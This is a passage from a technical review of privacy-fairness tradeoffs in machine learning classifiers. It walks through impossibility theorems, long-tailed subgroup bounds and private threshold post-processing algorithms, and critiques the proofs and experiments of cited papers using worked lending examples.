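The impossibility extends to equalized odds, since any classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity. Demographic parity can also rule out useful accuracy, even when outcomes are certain. If the groups are the same size and everyone in group 1 repays while everyone in group 0 defaults, a classifier that approves equal shares of both groups is right exactly half the time, no better than a constant classifier. Pinzón and colleagues believe that their results do not extend to demographic parity, which may be true of their method.

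Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive an upper bound on any classifier's accuracy for a given equalized odds gap, again without privacy. They compare this bound with the results of existing fair classifiers on COMPAS and two other datasets. How tight the bound is depends on how much the groups differ statistically.

### How much of the conflict comes from privacy

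In the savings example, no exactly fair algorithm can exceed an accuracy of 0.65, whether or not it is private, so the limit is not evidence against privacy. The same objection applies to the 2019 privacy result as Palamidessi stated it, which covers only some distributions, because Pinzón and colleagues' theorem gives distributions for which fairness alone rules out useful accuracy.

The objection does not apply to Agarwal's theorem, which covers every distribution and also holds for approximate fairness. By contrast, any positive γ avoids the impossibility that comes from fairness alone. Pinzón and colleagues wrote in the 2021 version of their paper that their theorem complements the earlier ones, and in the 2022 version that it strengthens them. "Complements" is more accurate for Agarwal's result, since neither theorem implies the other.

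The accuracy lost to privacy should therefore be measured by comparing a private, fair classifier with the best fair classifier, not the best classifier overall. On the source with arbitrary probabilities, exact equal opportunity by itself lowers the best possible accuracy from 0.87 to 0.85. Also requiring pure differential privacy, with a guarantee that every output is fair, lowers it to 0.62.

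## The view that private models must fail rare subgroups

Agarwal's proof requires pure differential privacy and a guarantee that every output is fair. Sanyal and colleagues argue that privacy and fairness still conflict without these two conditions if the data contain many rare subgroups. In their account, a private algorithm can be accurate overall and still be nearly useless for people in those subgroups.

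Sanyal and colleagues object to the earlier theorem partly on practical grounds. They write that pure differential privacy is "rarely used in practice" and that its unrealistic requirements may explain why the earlier papers contain no experiments. A lower bound on the unfairness of approximately private algorithms is also stronger, because every purely private algorithm is also approximately private. Sanyal and colleagues understate the scope of the earlier theorem when they describe it as concerning one constructed distribution, since Agarwal's version covers all distributions. They aim to work out how unfair a private model must be for a given ε and population.

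### A population with a long tail

They adapt their setting from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, who used it to explain why accurate models memorize some of their training data. In a long-tailed population, a few subgroups contain most of the people and a large number of tiny ones share the rest. Three numbers, p, N and k, define a simplified version with

- (1 − p)k common subgroups, each with probability 1/k, and
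- N rare subgroups, each with probability p/N.

The N rare subgroups together make up a share p of the population, and the training set has m records. The theorems let N and m grow together so that the ratio c = N/m stays fixed. As the dataset grows, a common subgroup gets more and more records, while a rare one still gets p/c on average.

In one of their examples, p = 0.2, k = 10 and N and m are both 100,000. For a lender, this would mean eight common types of applicant with about 10,000 past loans each, and 100,000 rare types that share the other 20,000 loans. About 82% of the rare types do not appear in the data, 16% appear once and fewer than 2% appear more often. Real data can look similar. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, describes each image by 40 yes/no attributes such as eyeglasses or bangs, and many combinations of these attributes appear in only one of its 160,000 training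 images.

In this model, everyone in a subgroup has the same true label, and the subgroups share no features. An algorithm may know in advance how likely each label is, but learning one subgroup's label does not help it predict another's. Sanyal and colleagues write ‖F‖∞ for the highest probability that any label has in any subgroup. If each type of applicant is equally likely to repay or default, ‖F‖∞ = 0.5. They average their error rates over all possible labellings of the subgroups.

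Sanyal and colleagues measure unfairness by the accuracy discrepancy, Γ, which is the error rate on the rare subgroups minus the overall error rate. In slides for the paper, they illustrate it with a model that predicts whether films are safe for children. Thrillers and superhero films each make up 40% of the films, and the model is wrong about 5% of them. Five rare genres, including mime and puppet films, make up 4% each, and the model's error rates on them range from 50% to 80% and average 70%. The overall error rate is 18%, so Γ = 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52. Γ also equals 1 − p times the difference between the rare and common error rates, where p is the rare subgroups' total share of the data. In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.65. Γ can't exceed 1 − p, because the difference in error rates can't exceed 1.

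The "minority group" is therefore everyone who belongs to any rare subgroup, and not people who share a group label such as sex.

### Why privacy hurts subgroups with few records

The central lemma gives a number of records below which a private algorithm must often be wrong. Let

s₀ = min(ln 2/ε, ln(1/2δ)), rounded down.

If a subgroup appears at most s₀ times in the data, any (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm misclassifies it with probability greater than (1 − ‖F‖∞)/3, on average over the possible labels.

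With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and two equally likely labels, (ln 2)/ε is 6.9 and ln(1/2δ) is 10.8. This gives s₀ = 6, and the error is above 0.5/3, or one in six.

The proof again relies on changing several records one at a time. Suppose a rare type of applicant has six past loans, and compare a dataset in which all six borrowers repaid with an otherwise identical one in which all six defaulted. Suppose the algorithm were right about this type at least two-thirds of the time on both datasets. On the second dataset, it would then predict repayment at most a third of the time. Changing six records can at most multiply that probability by e^0.6, or about 1.82, and add about 0.0001 because of δ. The algorithm would therefore predict repayment at most 61% of the time on the first dataset, which contradicts the assumption. So it must be wrong more than a third of the time on at least one dataset. Since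 both datasets are equally likely, its average error is more than one in six.

This argument uses only the worse of the two datasets. Combining the privacy inequalities for both gives a stronger bound for two equally likely labels. If a subgroup has ℓ records, the average error is at least about

1/(1 + e^(ℓε)).

With ε = 0.1, this is 48% for one record, 35% for six and 5% for thirty. The harm shrinks gradually as the number of records grows, with no sudden change at s₀.

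The term ln(1/2δ) also makes s₀ smaller than it needs to be. With δ = 0.00001, s₀ cannot exceed 10, however small ε is. The more general condition in the paper's appendix gives 69 records for ε = 0.01.

### An algorithm that flips labels

Sanyal and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a simple private algorithm. It flips each yes/no label in the data with probability η, then assigns each subgroup the majority label among its records. Subgroups with no records get a random label. The algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = ln((1 − η)/η), so η = 0.475 gives ε = 0.1.

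They calculate that it is wrong at least 35% of the time about a subgroup with fewer than five records, and at most 5% of the time about one with more than 6,000. The formulas behind these figures are

error ≥ (4η(1 − η))^(ℓ/2) / √(2ℓ) and error ≤ exp(−ℓ(1 − 2η)²/(8(1 − η))).

With four records, the lower bound on the error is 35.2%. The upper bound falls to 5% at about 5,000 records and 2.8% at 6,000. Both bounds are loose. If a coin toss settles ties, the algorithm's exact error is 47.5% for a subgroup with one or two records and 46.3% for one with three or four, which is barely better than guessing. About 1,100 records are enough to bring the error down to 5%.

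Even 1,100 records is far more than privacy requires. At the same ε, the exponential mechanism can choose each subgroup's label by scoring each label on how many records have it. For a subgroup with 59 records, it chooses correctly 95% of the time. Flipping labels requires more records because it adds noise to every record before counting.

In the lender's population, each common type has about 10,000 loans, and on average fewer than one of the 100,000 rare types has five or more loans. The label-flipping algorithm is almost never wrong about applicants from common types but is wrong about 49.5% of those from rare types. Its overall error is 9.9%, so Γ is 0.40.

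An algorithm without privacy would not do much better. It could memorize the label of every type in the data, but it would still have to guess for the 82% of rare types that are missing. Its error on rare types would be 41% and its overall error 8.2%, so Γ would be 0.33. Privacy adds only 0.07 to the discrepancy, and the lack of data accounts for the rest.

### The theorems about accurate algorithms

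Theorem 1 applies to private algorithms with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that make no mistakes on subgroups appearing more than once in the data. It states that for any α below 0.025, there are values of p and c and a family of label priors for which the overall error is at most α and Γ is at least 0.5.

These two figures are compatible because the rare subgroups can be a very small part of the population. If p = α, an algorithm that gets every common subgroup right has an overall error of at most α, even if it gets every rare one wrong. The published proof allows p up to 0.26 by capping the error on a rare subgroup at 10%. But the theorem requires at least ten labels, none with more than a 10% chance, so any algorithm is wrong at least 90% of the time about a subgroup it has never seen. With the proof's values of p = 0.26 and c = 10, the overall error would be about 23%, not 2.7%. The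 theorem still holds for smaller p.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that such an algorithm does worse than chance on rare subgroups. But with ten equally likely labels, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so an error a little over 50% is much better than chance.

The requirement of no mistakes on subgroups that occur more than once is also a problem, because no private algorithm can meet it if the labels are independent. Suppose a subgroup has two records and both labels change. The probability that the algorithm predicts the old label would have to drop from 1 to 0. With ε = 1.11 and δ = 0.01, changing two records can reduce a probability to 0 only if it was 0.04 or less. But the argument needs accuracy only on the common subgroups, which a private algorithm can achieve because they have so many records.

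Theorem 2 is more general and covers yes/no decisions. It allows an error of up to p₁ on subgroups with more than s₀ records, and gives the bound

Γ ≥ (1 − p) · (1 − ‖F‖∞)/3 · γ₀,

where γ₀ is roughly the share of rare subgroups with at most s₀ records. A smaller ε raises s₀, and a larger c leaves fewer records for each rare subgroup, so both push γ₀ towards 1. The bound also rises when labels are harder to predict in advance. The full version in the appendix subtracts (1 − p)p₁. At ε = 0.1 and with two equally likely labels, any private algorithm is still wrong about a third of the time on a subgroup with seven records, so p₁ has to be at least 0.33 and the full bound is negative. Here too, the remedy is to require accuracy only on the common subgroups.

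The result is consistent with the theorems that guarantee approximate fairness given enough data, because here each rare subgroup stays rare as the dataset grows. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) compares it with a result by Mangold and colleagues, in which the difference in fairness between private and non-private models shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size.

A more serious weakness is that Theorem 2 assumes p/c is at most 1, so rare subgroups have at most one record on average and at least 37% of them have none. Any algorithm, private or not, misclassifies an unseen subgroup with probability at least 1 − ‖F‖∞. If it makes no mistakes on common subgroups, its discrepancy is at least 0.37(1 − p)(1 − ‖F‖∞), which exceeds the theorem's bound. The bound is therefore true but does not show that privacy causes the unfairness.

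The lemma can show this if rare subgroups have a few more records. The table gives Γ for p = 0.2 and two equally likely labels, with no mistakes on common subgroups. The private figures are lower bounds for δ = 0, found by averaging 1/(1 + e^(ℓε)) over a Poisson distribution of records.

| Average records per rare subgroup (p/c) | Memorizing, no privacy | Private, ε = 1 | Private, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
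| 0.2 | 0.33 | at least 0.36 | at least 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.15 | at least 0.25 | at least 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.02 | at least 0.08 | at least 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | at least 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | at least 0.04 |

At ε = 0.1, privacy does the most damage when rare subgroups have between about three and ten records. An ordinary algorithm has enough data to learn such a subgroup, but a private one must largely ignore it. At ε = 1, the damage is smaller and mostly disappears once subgroups have ten records.

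Feldman's calculations also separate the error caused by privacy from the error caused by a shortage of data. Feldman's paper has a section on how much error privacy adds and another on why this amount differs between subgroups, although Sanyal and colleagues write that the paper focuses on neither privacy nor fairness. Feldman considers ten labels and 5,000 subgroups, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 records, the lowest error that any algorithm can achieve is about 1.8%, and protecting only the labels at ε = ln 6, or 1.8, adds about 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 records, the lowest error is 11.3% and privacy adds 3.5 points. If one dataset combined these two populations, privacy would add more than twice as much error for the smaller one, although the shortage of data would add even more. Feldman suggests that a weaker privacy guarantee for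 the smaller group could even out the added error, if the gain in accuracy justified the extra risk to its members.

### Very strict privacy

Theorem 3 covers the case where the algorithm need not be accurate. If ε is small enough, even the common subgroups have too few records for the algorithm to learn them, so it makes more mistakes about everyone and the discrepancy shrinks. Sanyal and colleagues describe this as achieving fairness by giving up accuracy.

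The theorem requires extreme privacy. In the lender's population, the common types have about 10,000 loans each, so the lemma applies to them only if ε is around 0.00007, and the theorem requires a δ far smaller than that. The theorem's guarantee is also weak. With two equally likely labels, it implies an overall error of at least about one in six, but lowers the limit on Γ only from 0.80 to 0.67. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the algorithm would ignore the data and have a 50% error on both common and rare types, so Γ would be zero. The theorem shows the direction of the effect but does not establish that any useful level of privacy leads to a small gap.

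### Experiments on four kinds of data

Sanyal and colleagues then trained private models on synthetic data and three public datasets.

| Data | Model | Minority group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic clusters with random yes/no labels | Neural network | Points in the many small clusters (20% or 50% of the data) |
| CelebA, 160,000 training images; predict gender | ResNet-50, an image network | Combinations of 11 attributes with fewer than 40 test images |
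| CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images; ten classes of object | ResNet-18, a smaller image network | Images unlike most others, according to influence scores |
| Law School, 21,000 student records; yes/no outcome | Random forest of ten decision trees | Students picked out by two yes/no attributes |

They trained models on the synthetic data with DP-SGD and first varied c. As the number of small clusters grew relative to the sample, accuracy on the minority fell while overall accuracy hardly changed. The discrepancy grew most at ε = 1, the strictest privacy setting in that comparison.

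With c fixed, the discrepancy rose and then fell as they increased ε. At the smallest values of ε, overall accuracy was about 60%, and the gap was small because the model did badly on everyone. As they relaxed privacy, the model became more accurate but less fair. Once overall accuracy passed about 80%, further increases in ε improved the minority's results and narrowed the gap. CIFAR-10 and Law School produced the same two phases, with the turn at overall accuracies of about 75% and 80% respectively. On CelebA, accuracy was high at every ε they tried, so only the second phase appeared, and the gap narrowed steadily as ε increased. When they repeated the CelebA test with cut-offs from 5 to 100 test images, the worst gap was smaller at higher cut-offs.

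The Law School result shows that the pattern also occurs outside DP-SGD, since it comes from private random forests, which use a different method. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because of how Sanyal and colleagues chose the minority. CIFAR-10 has no attributes that could define subgroups, so they used scores for how much a training image affects the model's prediction on that same image. A model tends to get a high-scoring image right only if the image was in its training data. The minority in the test set consists of images whose predictions depend heavily on one high-scoring training image. Differential privacy limits this kind of dependence, so private training was almost bound to do worse on these images.

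The lemma cannot explain most of the CelebA result either. CelebA has about eight times as many training images as test images, so a combination with just under 40 test images would typically have about 300 training images. The lemma covers subgroups with up to six records at ε = 0.1, and only those with no records at ε = 1. A private algorithm could in principle learn a subgroup of 300 at either setting, so the losses on such subgroups must come from the particular training method or the difficulty of the images rather than from a limit on all private algorithms.

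Sanyal and colleagues themselves report that a subgroup's small size is not enough to predict harm. Their original division of CelebA used attributes such as lipstick, heavy makeup, hats and eyeglasses. They then divided it by 11 other attributes, including blond hair, pale skin, rosy cheeks and neckties. The subgroups were very similar in size, but private training greatly increased the discrepancy only for small subgroups in the original set. They conclude that private training hurts some subgroups more than others regardless of size, but they do not establish why. They also acknowledge that their theorems depend on assumptions about the data, and that some real datasets may allow a better compromise between fairness and privacy.

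One likely reason is that real subgroups share features, whereas those in the theorems do not. A network that has learned to recognize gender from thousands of other faces may not need to see many people with pale skin and a necktie. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on synthetic data. Each example contained a signal common to its whole class and a noisy pattern that carried some information about the class. When the signal was strong, networks trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 were almost perfectly accurate. When it was weak, ordinary networks could do well by memorizing the noisy patterns, but private ones lost much of their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also derive error bounds that worsen faster for atypical examples as the privacy noise increases. These are upper bounds,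 so they do not prove that the errors themselves must be larger.

If shared features protect rare subgroups, a model that has already learned good features from public data should harm those subgroups less. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports that private models pretrained this way had disparities similar to those of equally accurate non-private models, but adds that this may hold only for subgroups above a minimum size.

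## The view that approximate fairness and privacy can be had together

Alongside their negative result, Cummings and colleagues proved in 2019 that a PAC learner can be private and, with high probability, approximately fair. Given enough examples, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner almost always finds a classifier nearly as accurate as the best one in the class it searches. The proof does not show that the learner runs in a reasonable time, so they also gave an efficient algorithm that is private, approximately fair and useful.

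The exponential mechanism can provide both privacy and approximate fairness. Suppose the lender uses it to pick one of a million candidate classifiers, with a score that rewards accuracy and penalizes large gaps. One record can change any score by at most 0.001, and every classifier with an unacceptable gap scores at least 0.1 below the best fair one. At ε = 1, each unfair classifier is at most e^(−50) times as likely to be picked as that fair one, so the chance of picking any of them is below 1 in 10¹⁵. At ε = 0.1, the factor rises to e^(−5), or about 0.7%, and a million unfair candidates could together be much more likely than the fair one. Ten times as many records would restore the e^(−50) factor, because each record would then change a score by at most 0.0001. Agarwal's theorem does not apply here because the algorithm has a tiny chance of choosing an unfair classifier.

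Later researchers worked out how much fairness and accuracy such methods lose for a given ε and number of records. Most of their algorithms use post-processing, which adjusts the trained model's decisions without changing the model.

### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose the lender has a model that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. To bring the groups' approval rates closer together, the lender can raise the usual approval threshold of ½ for one group and lower it for the other. Zeng and colleagues showed that, for demographic parity, the most accurate rule with a gap of at most γ has this form:

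- in group 1, approve if the chance of repaying is at least ½ + τ/(2π₁)
- in group 0, approve if the chance of repaying is at least ½ − τ/(2π₀)

π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of all applicants. The number τ, which is unrelated to trivial accuracy here, controls both thresholds. The lender chooses the τ closest to zero that brings the gap within γ.

The group shares appear in the formula because one approval changes the smaller group's rate more. Approving an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying reduces the lender's correct decisions by 0.2 on average, whichever group the applicant is in. But if group 1 is half the size of group 0, an approval in group 1 raises that group's rate twice as much as an approval in group 0 raises group 0's. The lender loses the least accuracy when a small further gain in fairness would reduce accuracy by the same amount in either group, so the smaller group's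 threshold has to move further.

For example, suppose group 0 makes up two-thirds of the applicants, and chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 0 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 1. The groups then repay at rates of 60% and 40%, as in the lender's original table, and trivial accuracy is again 53%. For γ = 0.05, τ is −0.071.

| | Threshold of ½ for everyone | Gap of at most 0.05 |
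| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold in group 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Threshold in group 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Approval rate in group 0 | 0.625 | 0.558 |
| Approval rate in group 1 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Accuracy | 0.713 | 0.705 |

Reducing the gap from 0.25 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the only decisions that change are those for people whose chance of repaying is close to ½. But the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides, which the law may not allow.

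This procedure uses the lender's past records twice, once to estimate the chances of repaying and once to choose τ. A private version needs to add noise to both steps. Jagielski and colleagues had already developed a private form of post-processing, but it protected only the group label. The algorithms below are meant to protect the whole record.

### Choosing the thresholds with one draw of noise

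Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, give a simple algorithm for a lender that holds all its data on one server:

1. Split the records in half. From one half, estimate the group shares and the chances of repaying, with Gaussian noise added to the shares and a random smooth function added to the estimates from which the chances are calculated.
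2. On the other half, work out the disparity for every possible τ, meaning group 1's approval rate minus group 0's. This gives a curve that never rises as τ increases.
3. Draw one random number from a normal distribution and shift the whole curve up or down by that amount.
4. Choose the τ closest to zero at which the shifted curve lies between −γ and γ.

One record can move the curve at any given τ by at most 2/n, where n is the number of records from the smaller group in the second half. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of

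2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε).

Xue and Yu prove that, with high probability, the gap in the population is at most γ plus a term of order 1/√N and a term of order 1/(Nε). The 1/√N term comes from measuring the gap on a sample and would be there even without privacy. They assume that neither group makes up a tiny share of the population.

With N = 10,000, the sampling term is 0.01. The privacy term is 0.0001 at ε = 1 and 0.001 at ε = 0.1. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they understate the error that privacy adds. In the lender's example, about 1,667 of the 5,000 records in the second half come from group 1. With δ = 0.00001, the privacy noise has a standard deviation of 0.006 at ε = 1 and 0.058 at ε = 0.1, while the sampling error is about 0.015. The noise is thus a minor source of error at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 it is nearly four times the sampling error.

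### A gap in the privacy proof, and a repair

The single draw of noise does not give the privacy that Xue and Yu claim for it. The measured curve is a step function that drops only at past borrowers' scores, so unless the algorithm chooses τ = 0, it chooses a borrower's score. If that borrower's record changes, the algorithm can no longer choose the same τ unless another borrower has the same score. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it can choose one borrower's score with a probability of about 4%, and changing the record reduces this to zero. Differential privacy permits a drop to zero only from a probability of δ or less.

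The proof misses this because it checks the privacy inequality only for events of the form "τ is at most t". Differential privacy requires the inequality for every set of outputs, including sets with a single number.

The exponential mechanism can do the same job without this problem. Before looking at the data, the lender fixes a list of, say, 1,000 values of τ, then scores each by how close its measured disparity is to the target. If each group is known to have at least 1,600 records in the second half, one record changes a score by at most 2/1,600. At ε = 1, with a probability of at least 95%, the chosen value's disparity is then at most 0.025 further from the target than that of the best value on the list. At ε = 0.1, the corresponding bound is 0.25. The average error in the lender's example is much smaller, about 0.0025 at ε = 1 and 0.025 at ε = 0.1. Apart from a logarithmic factor,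 the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/(Nε), as in the theorem. This step also satisfies pure differential privacy.

Xue and Yu point out that a lender that must keep the population gap below 0.05 has to aim for a smaller gap. At ε = 1, aiming for 0.025 keeps the gap below 0.05 about 95% of the time and lowers accuracy by another 0.2 percentage points. At ε = 0.1, even a lender that aimed for zero would exceed 0.05 more than 13% of the time. It would need more records, a larger permitted gap or weaker privacy.

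Xue and Yu also designed a more elaborate algorithm for organizations, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their data. It sorts the scores into a tree of nested intervals and adds separate noise to the count in each one. The rest of the search for τ uses only these noisy counts, so the staircase causes no difficulty. Each approval rate combines only a few counts, which keeps the total noise low. The proven limit on the gap is looser than for the simple algorithm because it includes the error in the estimated chances of repaying. But in a simulation with 7,200 records on one server, the two algorithms had nearly identical error rates and gaps. Splitting the same records among up to five servers made the classifier less accurate.

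### Four sources of extra error

An algorithm that satisfies the limit on the gap could still be inaccurate, so Xue and Yu also bound how much worse their classifier is than the best one with a gap of at most γ. Their measure weights each decision that differs from the best classifier's by how far the applicant's chance of repaying is from the fair threshold. The bound is the sum of four terms, whose size depends on the number of features, how smoothly the chance of repaying varies with them, and how many applicants are near the threshold. The table, which again omits constants and logarithms, gives the terms for two features, N = 10,000 and moderate values of the other two quantities (both exponents in the theorem equal to 1).

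| Source of extra error | Order | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning the chances of repaying | N^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Privacy in that step | (Nε)^(−2/3) | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Choosing τ | N^(−1) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Privacy in that step | (Nε)^(−2) | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 |

Nearly all of the error that privacy adds comes from learning who will repay, and a private lender would incur it even if it ignored fairness. Choosing τ is much easier because it is a single number estimated from thousands of records. If the unconstrained classifier already meets the fairness limit, the two terms for τ disappear.

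The difference grows with the number of features. With ten features and ε = 1, the first two terms are 0.22 and 0.19, which are too large for a useful guarantee. The terms for τ stay the same. These rates are for a method that assumes only smoothness. A lender willing to assume a simpler model, such as logistic regression, could learn from fewer records.

Ordinary accuracy can also change because the classifier's gap misses its target, but by at most |τ| times the size of the miss. In the lender's example, a miss of 0.058 changes accuracy by about 0.004, and accuracy rises if the gap is larger than the target.

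Xue and Yu prove only upper bounds. When the fairness limit has no effect, their rate matches the previously established optimal rate for private classification. When it does have an effect, the non-private error from choosing τ matches an earlier rate by Zeng and colleagues. Nobody has shown that the error privacy adds to this choice must be as large as the bound, so a better algorithm might reduce it. That error is already the smallest of the four terms, so a matching lower bound would matter more for the theory than for the lender.

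### How the algorithms performed

In simulations with 5,000 to 9,000 records and ε between 0.75 and 4, the simple algorithm kept the average gap below the permitted level. Without a fairness limit, the most accurate classifier for this population has a gap of 0.559. Error rates fell as the number of records, the permitted gap or ε increased.

Xue and Yu then used the Adult dataset of 48,842 US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 from features including age, type of employer and education, with gender as the group label. Both of their algorithms kept the gap within the limit, whereas classifiers trained without a fairness requirement exceeded it whenever the limit was small. The private classifiers made more mistakes than non-private ones with the same fairness limit, but the difference narrowed as ε increased.

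The results on 40,000 law school applications were less reassuring. As the permitted gap increased, the best non-private classifier's gap eventually stopped growing, but the private classifiers' gaps kept growing, though they stayed within the limit. Under strict privacy, the predicted admission rate for one racial group could fall almost to zero, while the other group's rose above its non-private level. Xue and Yu attribute this to bias in how they selected the data. It also shows that fairness depends heavily on the lender setting a low γ, because a generous limit leaves room for noise to increase the gap.

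Xue and Yu's simulations did not apply the full privacy guarantee. They used the actual group shares without noise and tuned the estimator on the training data. Xue and Yu also trained two classifiers, swapping the roles of the two halves of the data, and averaged them. Every record then contributes to both classifiers, so the guarantee for the average is 2ε rather than ε unless each classifier gets half of the privacy budget. A fully private version would need more noise than these results reflect.

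### DP2DP

*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) argues that privacy and fairness are not inherently at odds, and that earlier impossibility results often rest on unrealistic assumptions. Its algorithm, DP2DP, combines demographic parity with differential privacy and can handle more than two possible predictions.

In the first phase, the lender trains a private model on past loans whose outcomes it knows. It can use DP-SGD or add noise to the predictions of a model trained without privacy. In the second phase, it makes the predictions fair using a separate set of people whose features and group it knows. It does not need their outcomes, because demographic parity depends only on who gets approved. Since nobody's record appears in both sets, the privacy loss of the whole procedure is the larger of the two phases' losses, not their sum.

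The second phase works much like the group thresholds. The algorithm adds noise to the two group shares, then learns an adjustment to the score of each possible prediction, up for one group and down for the other. It finds the adjustments by running DP-SGD on a function that penalizes unfairness. That function has sharp corners, where small changes in the adjustments flip people's predictions, so Say and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. For two possible predictions, the algorithm has to learn only four numbers.

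They prove that the average gap, over the random data and the noise, is at most γ plus a term of order (log N)/√N, where N is the number of people in the second phase. The best non-private methods achieve 1/√N. With N = 10,000, these terms are 0.092 and 0.01, ignoring constants. A bound on the average also limits the probability of a large gap. For instance, if γ = 0 and the average gap is at most 0.01, the gap exceeds 0.1 with probability at most one tenth.

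This guarantee holds however bad the first phase's model is, which Say and colleagues present as an advantage. But it also means that the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy, since even a constant classifier would satisfy it. The evidence that DP2DP is accurate comes entirely from experiments.

The rate also depends on an assumption that the proof does not justify, namely that the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best prediction scores stays fixed as the sample grows. Larger samples will usually include people with smaller gaps. The smooth approximation works poorly for them, so the error from smoothing can shrink much more slowly than 1/√N. The experiments largely avoid this problem by using far less smoothing than the theorem prescribes. They also take 100 or 1,000 training steps, whereas the theorem requires N², which is 100 million for 10,000 people.

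### Does the accounting protect small groups?

DP-SGD gets some of its privacy from sampling. Each step uses a small random batch, so any one person's record usually has no effect on that step. The less often a person's record is sampled, the less noise the algorithm must add to protect that person.

DP2DP fills each place in a batch of b people by picking one of the two groups with equal probability and then picking a member of that group. Someone in a group of n people therefore appears b/(2n) times per batch on average, but the privacy analysis in the appendix uses a rate of b/N for everyone, as if the batch were drawn evenly from the whole dataset of N people.

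The two rates agree only if the groups are the same size. With 10,000 people and batches of 128, the analysis assumes that each person appears an average of 0.0128 times per batch. A member of a group of 500 actually appears 0.128 times, ten times as often, while members of the other group appear about half as often as assumed. The stated ε can therefore be too low for people in the smaller group. At low sampling rates, privacy loss grows roughly in proportion to the rate, so the actual ε for a group of 500 could be close to ten times the stated one. Basing the noise on the smaller group's actual rate corrects this, but it requires more noise and makes the adjustment less precise.

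The formula in the appendix also wrongly assumes that the algorithm adds the noise to the batch average. The algorithm adds it to the batch total and then divides by b, so with b = 128 the formula overstates the noise by a factor of 128. In their experiments, Say and colleagues set the noise with an accounting library from Google, which does not necessarily contain the same mistake.

Neither problem affects the measured accuracy or fairness, but both make it uncertain which ε the results belong to.

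### DP2DP in experiments

The synthetic data had 10,000 points, with 20 features and six classes. Say and colleagues used 6,000 for training, 2,000 for the fairness phase and 2,000 for testing. At a stated ε of 0.46, DP2DP's accuracy and gaps were very close to those of its non-private version and of an earlier non-private method. This held even when they aligned the group label almost perfectly with the classes, which would make an unconstrained classifier very unfair.

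On Adult, they used 102 variables, many more than Xue and Yu, with gender again as the group label. The fairness phase used data from about 9,800 people. At ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, DP2DP made fewer mistakes than earlier private methods at similar or smaller gaps, and it stayed close to its non-private version. One of those earlier methods, by Lowy and colleagues, protects only the group label, which is a weaker guarantee than DP2DP aims for. DP2DP also outperformed the earlier methods on datasets about credit card defaults and Parkinson's disease.

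How much these comparisons prove depends on the size of the smaller group. The two groups in the synthetic data are about equal in size, so the sampling error in the privacy analysis hardly matters there. For a group of a few hundred people, the noise needed to protect them would make it harder to keep the private results as close to the non-private ones.

### Other ways to combine the two

*Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2024) gives an algorithm that merges separate classifiers for each group into a single classifier satisfying demographic parity. A refined version adds differential privacy. The paper analyses its privacy, fairness and accuracy, and tests it on Adult and on credit card data. According to Xue and Yu, the paper's limit on the gap is similar to the one for the single noise draw. Two independent constructions therefore support the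 conclusion that the extra unfairness from privacy shrinks quickly as the data grow.

*The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) treats the problem more generally, as private optimization under constraints. One algorithm samples a solution with an exponential mechanism and satisfies pure differential privacy. Another, which satisfies approximate differential privacy, moves towards the best decision by solving a simpler linear problem at each step. For large problems, it needs fewer records than an earlier private method for relaxed equalized odds. The purely private algorithm matters for the dispute with Agarwal because it means that δ > 0 is not the only way to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

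Alabi also proves a lower bound on the error of any algorithm for private constrained optimization, under either pure or approximate differential privacy, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in that general problem. The bound does not establish whether the extra error from choosing group thresholds privately in Xue and Yu's analysis is as small as possible, because they study a narrower problem, which their smoothness assumptions make easier.

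All of these methods try to limit the losses from adding privacy. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (Khalili et al., 2020) describes a setting in which the noise itself can make decisions fairer. An employer or college with a limited number of places scores applicants using a trained model that it cannot inspect or change. It then selects applicants with the exponential mechanism, which gives higher scorers a better chance but does not guarantee them a place.

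Suppose the lender can fund one of two applicants, both of whom would repay. The model gives the applicant from group 0 a score of 0.9 and the applicant from group 1 a score of 0.6. If the lender always chooses the higher score, the gap between their chances of being funded is 1 in this case. If scores range from 0 to 1, the exponential mechanism with ε = 1 picks the applicant from group 0 about 54% of the time, which reduces the gap to 0.07. The choice also reveals little about either applicant's score.

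Khalili and colleagues focus on equal opportunity and extend the analysis to demographic parity. They show that the exponential mechanism can make the selection perfectly fair, and in their experiments it improved both fairness and privacy with a slight loss of accuracy. The gain comes from making the selection more like a lottery, in which qualified applicants from both groups have the same chance. An employer that relied heavily on this randomness would lose most of the information in the scores.

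Random selection also protects different people than the other methods do. It hides the scores of current applicants but doesn't protect the people whose records trained the model, because the model was finished before the selection began. A lender that also wanted to protect its past borrowers would still have to train the model privately.

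## The view that only the group label needs protection

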